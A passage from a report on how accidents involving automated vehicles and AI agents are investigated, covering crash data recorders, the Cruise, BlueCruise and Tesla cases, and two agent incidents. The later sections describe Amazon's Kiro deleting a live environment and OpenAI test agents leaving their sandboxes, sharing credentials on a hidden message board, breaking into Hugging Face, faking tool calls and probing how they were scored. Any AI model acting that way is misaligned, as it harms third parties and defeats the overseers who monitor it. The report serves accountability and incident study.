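In the deletion example, the model's developer is furthest from the event but may know the most about the general risk, because it can test the model on thousands of ambiguous instructions and collect complaints from many customers. The trace of this run may show that the model misread "clear out", but not whether the developer knew how often this happened or warned anyone. An investigator would need the developer's test results and the documentation it gave to the deployer. The developer could fairly reply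 that it did not know its model would have power to delete a customer database.

The deployer did know that, and its position is the closest to Uber's. It gave the agent access, chose which actions needed approval, and could have limited the damage even without understanding why a model misreads instructions. A configuration log may show when someone switched off the approval step, but finding out why will probably require messages or interviews. Switching it off to save time after repeated warnings is worse than switching it off because the tool's owner had promised a safeguard of its own.

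The tool owner may not have known that an agent was using its product. If it built the tool for trained administrators who type each command, leaving out a confirmation step might have been reasonable. That defence is weaker if the owner advertised the tool for use with agents, or if its records show that much of its traffic already came from agents. The contract also matters, because it may specify which company has to check large deletions.

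The user's words are usually in the trace, which makes them the easiest part of the case to document, so an investigator may give them too much weight. The instruction to "clear out" was a but-for cause, since a clearer one would probably have prevented the deletion. But the employee may have had no training and no reason to think that the agent could delete anything permanently. If the deployer had kept the approval step and given it to this employee, the case would be more like Tempe. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests is likely to read the next one less carefully, but the log would still record that they clicked "approve". To judge that approval fairly, an investigator would need to know how many requests the employee received, how clearly each one described the action, and whether the deployer knew that people were approving them without reading.

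*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes scoring each party from 0 to 1 for each harm on several dimensions of responsibility, then weighting the dimensions by importance. The scores would make disagreements easier to see, and the paper also proposes recording the weights. Someone must still choose them, though, and no log can show whether knowledge should count twice as much as control. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a chain of responsibility among many agents may have no unique end, and that judgements will come to depend on assessments by independent parties with different criteria.

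*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points to company law as a precedent, because it can hold a firm liable as a single entity without dividing the blame among its employees. This would help a claimant when one company runs all the agents involved. It would have helped less in the deletion example, where the developer, the deployer and the tool owner are separate companies. They may have agreed in advance who pays, and an indemnity clause can shift the whole cost to the company whose failure was least serious.

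## What do vehicle records capture, and who controls them?

People who dispute responsibility for a crash usually turn first to the vehicle's records, which may be of three kinds. An event data recorder (EDR) stores how the vehicle moved just before and during a crash. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records when automation was in control. The manufacturer may also keep its own logs of the vehicle's sensors and software. Regulators prescribe what EDRs and DSSADs must contain, but in the US the manufacturer largely decides what its own logs contain, and it often controls access to them.

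### How the vehicle moved

An event data recorder (EDR) keeps only the last few seconds of data and saves them when a crash triggers it. The US rules (49 CFR Part 563) cover measurements such as speed, braking and accelerator position. They require five seconds of pre-crash data, at two samples a second.

In December 2024 NHTSA decided to require event data recorders (EDRs) to capture 20 seconds of pre-crash data at ten samples a second, because its research had found that five-second recordings often missed critical manoeuvres at junctions or before a vehicle left the road. Manufacturers objected that they would need more memory, and more reserve power to save the data if a crash cut the electrical supply. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) gave them longer to comply. The requirement will apply to a quarter of each large manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles from September 2028 and to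 all of them from September 2031. No US rule requires a car to have an EDR, although nearly all new cars do.

EDRs are least dependable when a car hits a pedestrian. Under part 563, a crash triggers the recorder if it changes the car's speed by 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds, or if it sets off an airbag or a similar restraint. A two-tonne car that hits a 60-kilogram person at 40 mph loses only about 1 mph from the impact itself, so the EDR may save nothing. Any record it does save normally ends a fraction of a second after the impact and leaves out whatever the car did next.

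The EU made EDRs compulsory for new passenger models in July 2022 and for all new passenger vehicles by July 2024. European recorders must also store the state of safety systems such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), these records effectively capture the use of Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver must keep watching the road. The NTSB says European recorders cover the 30 seconds before a crash, but UN Regulation 160, whose technical requirements the EU adopted, requires most of the driving data only for the last five seconds.

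The text of that regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the crash from the recorded data. The exclusions protect drivers' privacy, but a copied file cannot show by itself which crash it came from. An investigator therefore has to document who took the file from which car, and compare the speeds it recorded with the damage and the marks on the road.

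### Who or what was driving

UN Regulation 157 requires a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) in cars with an automated lane keeping system, which can drive in a motorway lane without the driver watching the road. The DSSAD logs when the system switched on or off and why it switched off, for example because the driver turned the wheel. It also logs requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and serious failures.

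Each entry has a date and a time accurate only to within one second, which is too coarse to place the car on the road. But when several entries share a time, the DSSAD must preserve their order, so an investigator can still establish whether a driver took over before or after a collision.

In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (2025), Chen and Hynd describe work on a new specification for the UN's planned regulation on automated driving systems generally. In June 2025, the UN forum for vehicle regulations endorsed guidance on data storage systems for automated driving (DSSADs) while negotiators were still discussing how to include them in that regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025).

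The UN bodies have not been entirely consistent about what a DSSAD is for. The project's description promises "particular attention to liability issues", but the working party later agreed that liability was not the primary goal, though the data could be used for it (minutes on GlobalAutoRegs). A court can use DSSAD data to decide whether to examine the driver's conduct or the system's. If the system was driving, the data can add little more. In Tempe, for example, an EDR and a DSSAD could have shown the automated car slowing slightly and the operator steering too late, but not the changing labels that the software gave to Herzberg.

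The US industry has a voluntary standard for a more detailed record. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) defines a minimum set of data to supplement the EDR, on the grounds that an ADS "could be the only witness of a collision event".

| Record | What it holds | Time covered | How an outsider gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDR | Speed, braking, pedal position, restraints; in the EU also the state of assistance systems | Seconds around a crash | With a commercially available tool in the US or through a standard interface in the EU, subject to privacy law |
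| DSSAD | Changes of control, requests to take over, emergency manoeuvres, failures | Many trips, until new entries overwrite old ones | Through an electronic interface, subject to national law |
| Manufacturer's logs | Whatever the company chose, such as detected objects, predicted paths and video | From two seconds to a whole trip | Usually with the company's help or under legal compulsion |

### What Ford's cars kept

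The NTSB encountered the limits of voluntary logging when it investigated two fatal crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered in either crash. Both cars' EDRs stored all the data the law required, which included nothing about BlueCruise.

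Ford had fitted its own module that could record BlueCruise data, but it saved no data from the San Antonio crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the reason, but police photographs and body camera footage showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, so it still had some power. The investigators never found out why the data were missing. Ford also collected data from the car wirelessly, but those data stopped five and a half minutes before the impact.

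The driver-monitoring system left a better record in San Antonio. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the road for one second in total, in three glances of no more than 0.4 seconds each, and spent the rest of the time looking at the central screen. Every glance at the road restarted the countdown to a warning. The investigators could explain the system's behaviour because they had both the measurements and the rule the software applied to them.

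In Philadelphia, Ford's module did capture the crash, but it was designed to keep only two seconds of data from before the impact. A driver at 72 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 0.8 g needs about 380 feet to stop, so the driver must notice the hazard about 3.6 seconds before reaching it. The record therefore began after the last moment when such a driver could have noticed the stopped cars and avoided them. It was also too short for the NTSB to fully assess how the car ahead had moved before swerving around the stopped cars, and whether it had hidden them from the Ford until late.

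The investigators could not read any of the BlueCruise data without Ford's support, and Ford had to obtain a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitor. The NTSB says that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

In a statement to CNN, carried by KVIA, Ford said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations. That finding is less reassuring for the San Antonio crash, because the main module saved no data from it. Shepardson reported that NHTSA still had three BlueCruise investigations pending.

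### What companies must report in the US

Regulators can ask for a log only if they know about the crash. Since 2021, NHTSA has required the companies it names in a standing order to report certain crashes involving an ADS or a Level 2 system. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies if the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

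| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, someone taken to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report for this alone |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage, if the ADS vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

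The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, which can come from the car, a news story or a lawsuit. Companies must update reports of serious crashes if they learn something materially new. They may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. These are the items most likely to help outsiders understand why the system behaved as it did.

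The order runs until April 2028. In May 2026 the agency announced it would keep the current form, and it declined requests to add near misses because of the burden on companies. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) also mentions a planned rule to make the requirements permanent, and describes the order as an early-warning mechanism that collects enough information to identify crashes worth following up. The reports are therefore a starting point for an investigation, not an explanation of what happened.

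The reports are not a reliable count of incidents either, because the order does not require cars to record whether automation was on or to alert the manufacturer to a crash. Ford learned of one of the two BlueCruise crashes from a message board and of the other from the NTSB. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 incidents, about 85 per cent of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of most of its incidents through its cars' wireless connections, whereas Ford had not designed its data collection to detect reportable crashes. Differences in use and performance may explain some of the gap, but closer monitoring also makes a company look worse in these figures.

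### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

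Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Exponent found the software had misidentified the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her, and the car's own position. Fortune (2024) added that the software had wrongly labelled the event a side collision, so the car began to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop.

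An EDR could not have supported this explanation. The impact might not have triggered it, and if it had, the recording would have ended before the car moved off again. A DSSAD might have recorded a collision followed by an attempt to reach a safe stopping place, but Exponent needed Cruise's own data to show that a wrong label caused the attempt.

Fortune reported that Cruise's internal investigation could not establish exactly what the company's remote assistance team saw that evening. A car's stored video shows what its cameras captured, but investigators need other evidence to show which images reached a remote worker's screen and whether the worker was looking.

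Cruise had video of the dragging within hours. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its dealings with regulators, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Staff tried to play the full video during those meetings, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and nobody told the officials about the dragging. Cruise initially maintained that it had shown the complete video to the California Department of Motor Vehicles. It later acknowledged that the department suspended its driverless permits on 24 October partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its first written reports to NHTSA, which it filed under an earlier version of the standing order.

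Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise intended to mislead them. The firm was not disinterested. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that its clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. In November 2024, however, the US Department of Justice announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and would pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

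NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty that September for the incomplete reports, and Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with California's utilities regulator. The other consequences were larger. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff. Cruise apologised for the woman's injuries and for "breaching the trust of our regulators", and said it was cooperating with the investigations. GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

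The video in this case was intact, but officials missed the dragging because they relied on Cruise to show it to them. A copy of the whole file on the first day would have let them see it for themselves.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the claimants had to find out whether the data still existed. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance engaged. While he reached for a phone he had dropped, the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and severely injuring him. Electrek gives the speed as roughly 62 mph, and Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* gives 65.

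For years, neither the police nor the claimants had the detailed Autopilot data from the crash, and Tesla said it did not have them either. The claimants hired a hacker to decode a chip they still had from the car. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the hacker found the missing data and that Tesla later told the court it had held them on its own servers all along. At trial, the claimants presented evidence that the car had sent Tesla a package of crash data within minutes and then deleted its own copy. The Associated Press reported that Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly believed it did not have the data.

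According to Quimbee's summary of the case, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians. Because the claimants had this data, they could ask why the car had neither warned McGee in time nor stopped. Otherwise, Tesla could have argued that the sensors had never registered the hazard, and nobody outside the company could have tested that claim.

Tesla responded that McGee was solely at fault because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. An ordinary EDR stores speed and pedal position, so outsiders can often obtain the kind of evidence Tesla used in its defence. But the evidence of what Autopilot had detected was in a file that Tesla said it did not have.

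Neither kind of data could establish what Tesla should have designed. The claimants argued, among other things, that the company should not have let drivers use Autopilot on a road it was not intended for. That argument depended on Tesla's manuals, warnings and engineering choices.

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. McGee had settled separately, so Tesla was the only defendant at trial. The jury valued the losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The verdict does not show how much weight the jurors gave to the recovered data or to the dispute over it.

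Electrek reports that the trial judge, Beth Bloom, sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 over its conduct in the case, which she called "willful" and "deliberate". On 20 February 2026 she upheld the judgment, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supported" the jury's findings. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

Two business-friendly groups backed the appeal in July. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to punish, and stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to what it considers a new duty to fit non-standard features. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

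### Keeping, obtaining and checking the evidence

A record may be missing for innocent or culpable reasons, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Tesla said it failed to produce the Benavides data by mistake, and nobody established why Ford's module saved nothing in San Antonio. Investigators are more likely to find out if they copy a module's whole memory before anyone switches it on again. They should also ask the manufacturer for everything the car uploaded and for the server's record of those uploads. If the car's memory shows an upload that the company did not hand over, investigators can pursue that specific file.

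EDRs are the easiest records to access. Part 563 requires manufacturers to make a tool for reading them commercially available, and under the federal Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Other people generally need the owner's consent, a court order or another legal exception. No comparable US rule gives access to the software logs. The claimants in *Benavides* had the original chip, an expert who could decode it and several years to do so. Few injured people will have all three, and police will seldom have the time in an ordinary crash investigation.

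Rules against tampering can help show that nobody altered a file after a crash, but they cannot supply a label or a predicted path that the manufacturer never recorded. Another EU regulation on EUR-Lex requires manufacturers to protect EDR data against manipulation and make them available through a standardised interface. In the US, a group from the engineering body IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt a standard that would lock recorded data with encrypted keys while keeping the data accessible to the owner. The group also asked NHTSA to drop the delay to its new EDR rule, but NHTSA went ahead with the delay.

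As in Tempe, outside evidence can confirm a car's speed but not the labels its software assigned. An independent expert could test a label, such as the side collision in the Cruise case, by running the raw sensor data through the same version of the software. Reproducing the label would support the company's log. For this test, the company would have to keep both the data and the software and let the expert use them.

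The NTSB has been asking for better records since 2017, when it recommended that the US Department of Transportation define the data needed to understand automated control systems in a crash. It also asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to record those data and keep them readily available to the NTSB and NHTSA. Neither recommendation led to a recording requirement. In 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider adding data on Level 2 systems to its event data recorder (EDR) rule.

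After the Ford crashes, the NTSB replaced its old recommendations with narrower ones. It asked NHTSA to require that new Level 2 vehicles record whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and what faults occurred, and that they automatically notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes. With such an EDR, the police in both cities would have known whether BlueCruise was on. But the minimum list does not include the objects the software detected or the paths it predicted, so investigators would still need Ford's data to find out why the cars did not brake.

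## What have investigations of AI agent incidents established so far?

The NTSB depended on Ford to read the BlueCruise data, but it could demand the data by law and publish its findings. Nobody who has published an account of an AI agent incident had both powers. Two incidents show what investigators could learn without them. In December 2025 an Amazon cloud service failed after engineers reportedly let a coding agent work on it, and Amazon has not published its records. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI let outside researchers read more than a thousand of the agents' traces.

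### A 13-hour outage with two explanations

The Amazon service was Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending. It failed for 13 hours in one region, in mainland China. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

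Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A role, the set of permissions that a person or program works under, had the wrong settings. Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual work. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure what it may do, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

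These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon did not describe what Kiro did in its statement, so it did not specifically deny the deletion. The newspaper's sources, as reported, did not claim that the permissions were right. One senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Kiro most likely deleted the environment using permissions it should not have had.

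Outsiders cannot check this, because Amazon posted its post-mortem only internally, according to The Decoder. They do not know what the engineers asked for, what the role allowed, or whether anybody approved the deletion. The entry in the public AI Incident Database adds no evidence of its own and appears to rest on one article, The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026), which relies on the Financial Times.

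The two sides also disagreed about a second incident. Amazon called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. Amazon was therefore denying only that the event had affected AWS, though a reader could easily have taken the denial to mean that nothing had happened.

### Agent error or misconfigured access?

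If both accounts of the outage are right, both failures were but-for causes. The service would have kept running if Kiro's role had been too narrow to allow the deletion, or if Kiro had chosen a less drastic action.

Amazon's point that any tool could have done the same shows that the permission was dangerous. To show that the agent made no difference, Amazon would need evidence that an engineer doing the job by hand would also have deleted the environment. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company called the involvement of AI a coincidence. This implies that an agent with that permission is no more likely than an engineer to do something destructive. Amazon could test this by replaying the task many times and comparing the results with its engineers' past repairs, but it has published no such comparison.

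Engadget also reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80 per cent of its staff to use the tool every week. When nearly everyone uses an agent, it will be in use during many failures it did not cause. But managers who push staff to adopt a tool also take on more responsibility for limiting what it can do.

The two explanations lead to different repairs. A company that blames access will narrow its roles and check who holds them, while one that blames the agent's decision will retrain the agent, require approval for deletions or keep it away from live systems. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, but its statement does not specify whether colleagues review every change or only who gets access. Reviewing every change could catch a bad decision by a person or an agent, but if colleagues review only access, an agent with the correct role could still delete the wrong thing.

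When different companies build and deploy an agent, the choice of explanation also affects who pays, because an agent's error implicates the developer and a bad permission implicates the deployer. Amazon was both developer and deployer, but it also sells Kiro, so blaming a user protects the product.

A similar argument followed outages at Amazon's shopping site in early 2026. The contributing factors listed in a briefing note for an engineering meeting included "novel GenAI usage", for which safeguards were not yet fully established (Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026)). The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that somebody had deleted a reference to AI before the meeting (Fortune (2026)). Unlike the NTSB's corrections to its Tempe findings, this change became public only through the newspaper's reporting.

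In a blog post that Fortune cited, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in this case an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". But it also described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and faulted its systems for letting a user's error spread too far. On this account, the agent's advice was probably a but-for cause, unless the engineer would have made the same mistake after reading the wiki directly. The outdated page and the missing limit on damage were probably but-for causes too. A safety board could list all three as contributing factors, whereas Amazon blamed the missing limit and dismissed the agent's role.

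### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string as proof. The agents could run code in isolated sandboxes without direct internet access. They could also fetch software packages from Artifactory, a package store OpenAI hosted, and until early July many runs shared the same Artifactory credentials. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers its products use to block dangerous cyber activity, to measure what the models could do without them.

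This timeline condenses the technical report that OpenAI published in August, with one entry from Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents in Artifactory, and others later do the same |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, but they advise that it need not stop |
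| 4 to 6 July | Artifactory fails, and OpenAI discovers the compromise, rebuilds the service and removes the shared credentials |
| 7 July | The cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's production servers and download four private code repositories |
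| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 to 20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days' work at OpenAI's premises. The investigators had about 1,300 traces with the agents' raw chains of thought and 1.2 million message board entries, most of them fragments of files. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Around 95 per cent were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.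 The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with fewer safeguards than usual.

The identity of the attacker is the best-supported finding, because the victim had its own records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials during its response to the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. In this case, two companies with different interests held records of the same actions, whereas in Tempe only Uber had recorded what the software detected.

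Wijk and colleagues also tested whether their dataset was complete. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the traces for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in the dataset produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant board activity, and that the traces captured a little over 90 per cent of it. Container resets had removed some of the rest. The traces didn't record when individual actions happened, so the researchers had to reconstruct those times too.

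### Why the agents attacked

Many ExploitGym tasks may be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to the board. However, agents that worked for longer were also more likely to find the board, which may explain some of the difference.

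The two reports disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags, so they no longer needed to steal them. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. If so, securing the solutions better would not have removed their main reason for the attack.

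The agents wrongly believed that the scorer read transcripts. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting a computed flag. This false belief was part of the reason for the attack, and investigators could not have learned of it from a log of commands alone.

OpenAI traced the behaviour further back, to training. It reports that agents sometimes earned rewards after cheating or probing their surroundings, and that such behaviour increased over training runs that contributed to the research model. The account is plausible, and more credible because it reflects badly on the company. But it rests on OpenAI's own review of training records, which the METR and Redwood work did not cover.

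### When the agent's record is wrong

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked tool calls in at least 96 of the traces they examined, about 7 per cent. An agent could appear to run one command while running another. In one trace, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Every fake the researchers found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

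This seems to conflict with OpenAI's report, which states that no attempt OpenAI observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Perhaps OpenAI meant different logs from the transcripts it gave the researchers, but neither report explains the discrepancy, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication. An investigator can settle such a question with a record that the agent could not reach. Hugging Face's logs may provide one for the commands that agents ran on its servers.

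An agent can also give a false account without trying to deceive anyone. The agent that started the main message board apparently believed that many others had discovered the same way of communicating at the same time, when in fact they were following its example. An investigator who relied on its chain of thought would have missed the board's origin.

Individual traces often ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they caught some of its errors only after some time. They also could not rule out that it had lied. They checked what they could by hand, but could not verify every anecdote in their report.

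### Would better safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI makes several claims about what would have prevented or limited the incident. In preliminary experiments, its production software and system prompt cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

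OpenAI published too little detail for outsiders to check these claims, and the METR and Redwood work did not cover how effective its safeguards were. OpenAI does not name the model behind the hundredfold figure. It stopped running the research model on 25 July and told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers could not use it, which rules out replaying the incident on that model. A hundredfold reduction would leave about 12 of the 1,200 agents on the board. Fewer participants would have recruited fewer others, but a single agent found the working credentials and shared them with everyone.

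The claim about monitoring has a different weakness, which is that an alert prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, responders received an alert, traced it to the right evaluation and let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff must pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The earlier alert might have led to a different result under that rule, so whether monitoring would have prevented the harm depends on the procedure as much as on the monitor.

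This incident also shows that better access controls are not always enough. After the first compromise, OpenAI removed the shared credentials and blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. Tighter permissions would probably have been enough for Kiro, since nobody has reported that it tried to get around its limits, but OpenAI's agents searched for new routes whenever one closed. Securing access was still necessary, but a company running agents like these also has to change their behaviour or stop the run.

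The best-supported counterfactual concerns the human decision to restart the evaluations. Keeping them paused would almost certainly have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out came from runs launched after the restart. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or how significant it was, when they dealt with the compromise. Yet the responders on 27 June had already identified that Artifactory was being used as an improvised message board. Both statements can be true if the information never reached the leaders. To check whether it did, an investigator would need internal messages and interviews, which OpenAI has not published.

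| To establish | AWS outage | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Amazon accepts the outage; Kiro's actions rest on unnamed employees | Largely settled for 7 to 13 July; much of the rest depends on OpenAI |
| Why the agent acted | Open | Role of impossible tasks well supported; immediate motive disputed; role of training asserted by OpenAI |
| What would have prevented it | Correct permissions, implied by Amazon and plausible on either account | A longer pause, almost certainly; effect of the new safeguards asserted by OpenAI |
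| Whether the law treats the act as a cause | Open | Open |
| Who is accountable | Amazon blames a user; open | OpenAI accepts that its models did it; individual decisions open |

### Who had the power to investigate?

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced a review with outside advisers, overseen by the company's own Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI retained one adviser, the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers, an arrangement that in the US can keep an expert's work confidential in later lawsuits. METR and Redwood accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its model, which the researchers valued at roughly $400,000. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and METR and Redwood's is 91.

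| | NTSB on Tempe | METR and Redwood on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Set by the board | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI, which set the dates |
| Access to records | Legal power to demand them | Whatever OpenAI supplied, including data requested later |
| Tests | Visibility and braking tests, Volvo's simulation | No access to the main model |
| Management decisions | Interviews, policies, personnel files | Out of scope |
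| Control over publication | The board, after notice to the company | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

Wijk and colleagues mark OpenAI's removals in the text, including one about how the research model was trained and used, and report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They had better evidence than the NTSB in one respect, because they could read an agent's reasoning at the moment it joined the attack, whereas no record showed why Uber's software labelled a woman as a car. Researchers dispute how closely such reasoning reflects what drives a model. The larger gap is in evidence about OpenAI as a company. The NTSB drew most of its findings about Uber's safety culture from that kind of evidence.

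*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. Some of the attorneys general are acting jointly, and those of Florida, Montana, Alabama and California are each acting alone. Several of these bodies can compel evidence, but none is a standing accident investigator whose only task is to find causes. None appears to have published findings by early December 2026. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

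Nguyen and colleagues warn that calling agents "rogue" hides the decisions of the people who built and ran them, and that an inquiry focused on the model may end up serving as the company's defence. The evidence from 27 June and 7 July supports them. But a company can also gain by directing attention away from the model, as Amazon did by blaming a user. Simmons (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* that Anthropic attributed its own agent incidents to failures of the testing environment. Such an explanation may be correct and still leave out why the model used the opening it was given. An investigator therefore needs evidence about both the environment and the model's behaviour, whichever one the company prefers to discuss.

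Outsiders can do much less without a company's cooperation. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours using public data to examine reports that OpenAI agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. They found that agents had entered staging environments, which developers use to test websites before release, and had probed several other organisations' sites. But some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, so the team could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data.

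## What should be recorded and reported after an AI agent incident?

Agents can erase records, as some of OpenAI's did, but more often evidence is missing because nobody recorded it. In a presentation on incident response hosted by the US standards agency NIST, AWS (2026) said that customers lack logs of prompts and replies, histories of model versions and traces of agents' decisions. It warned that such evidence does not exist unless it is collected before the incident.

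Ezell and colleagues decide what to collect by first identifying the causes an investigator may have to test, and then the records needed to test them.

### Three kinds of cause

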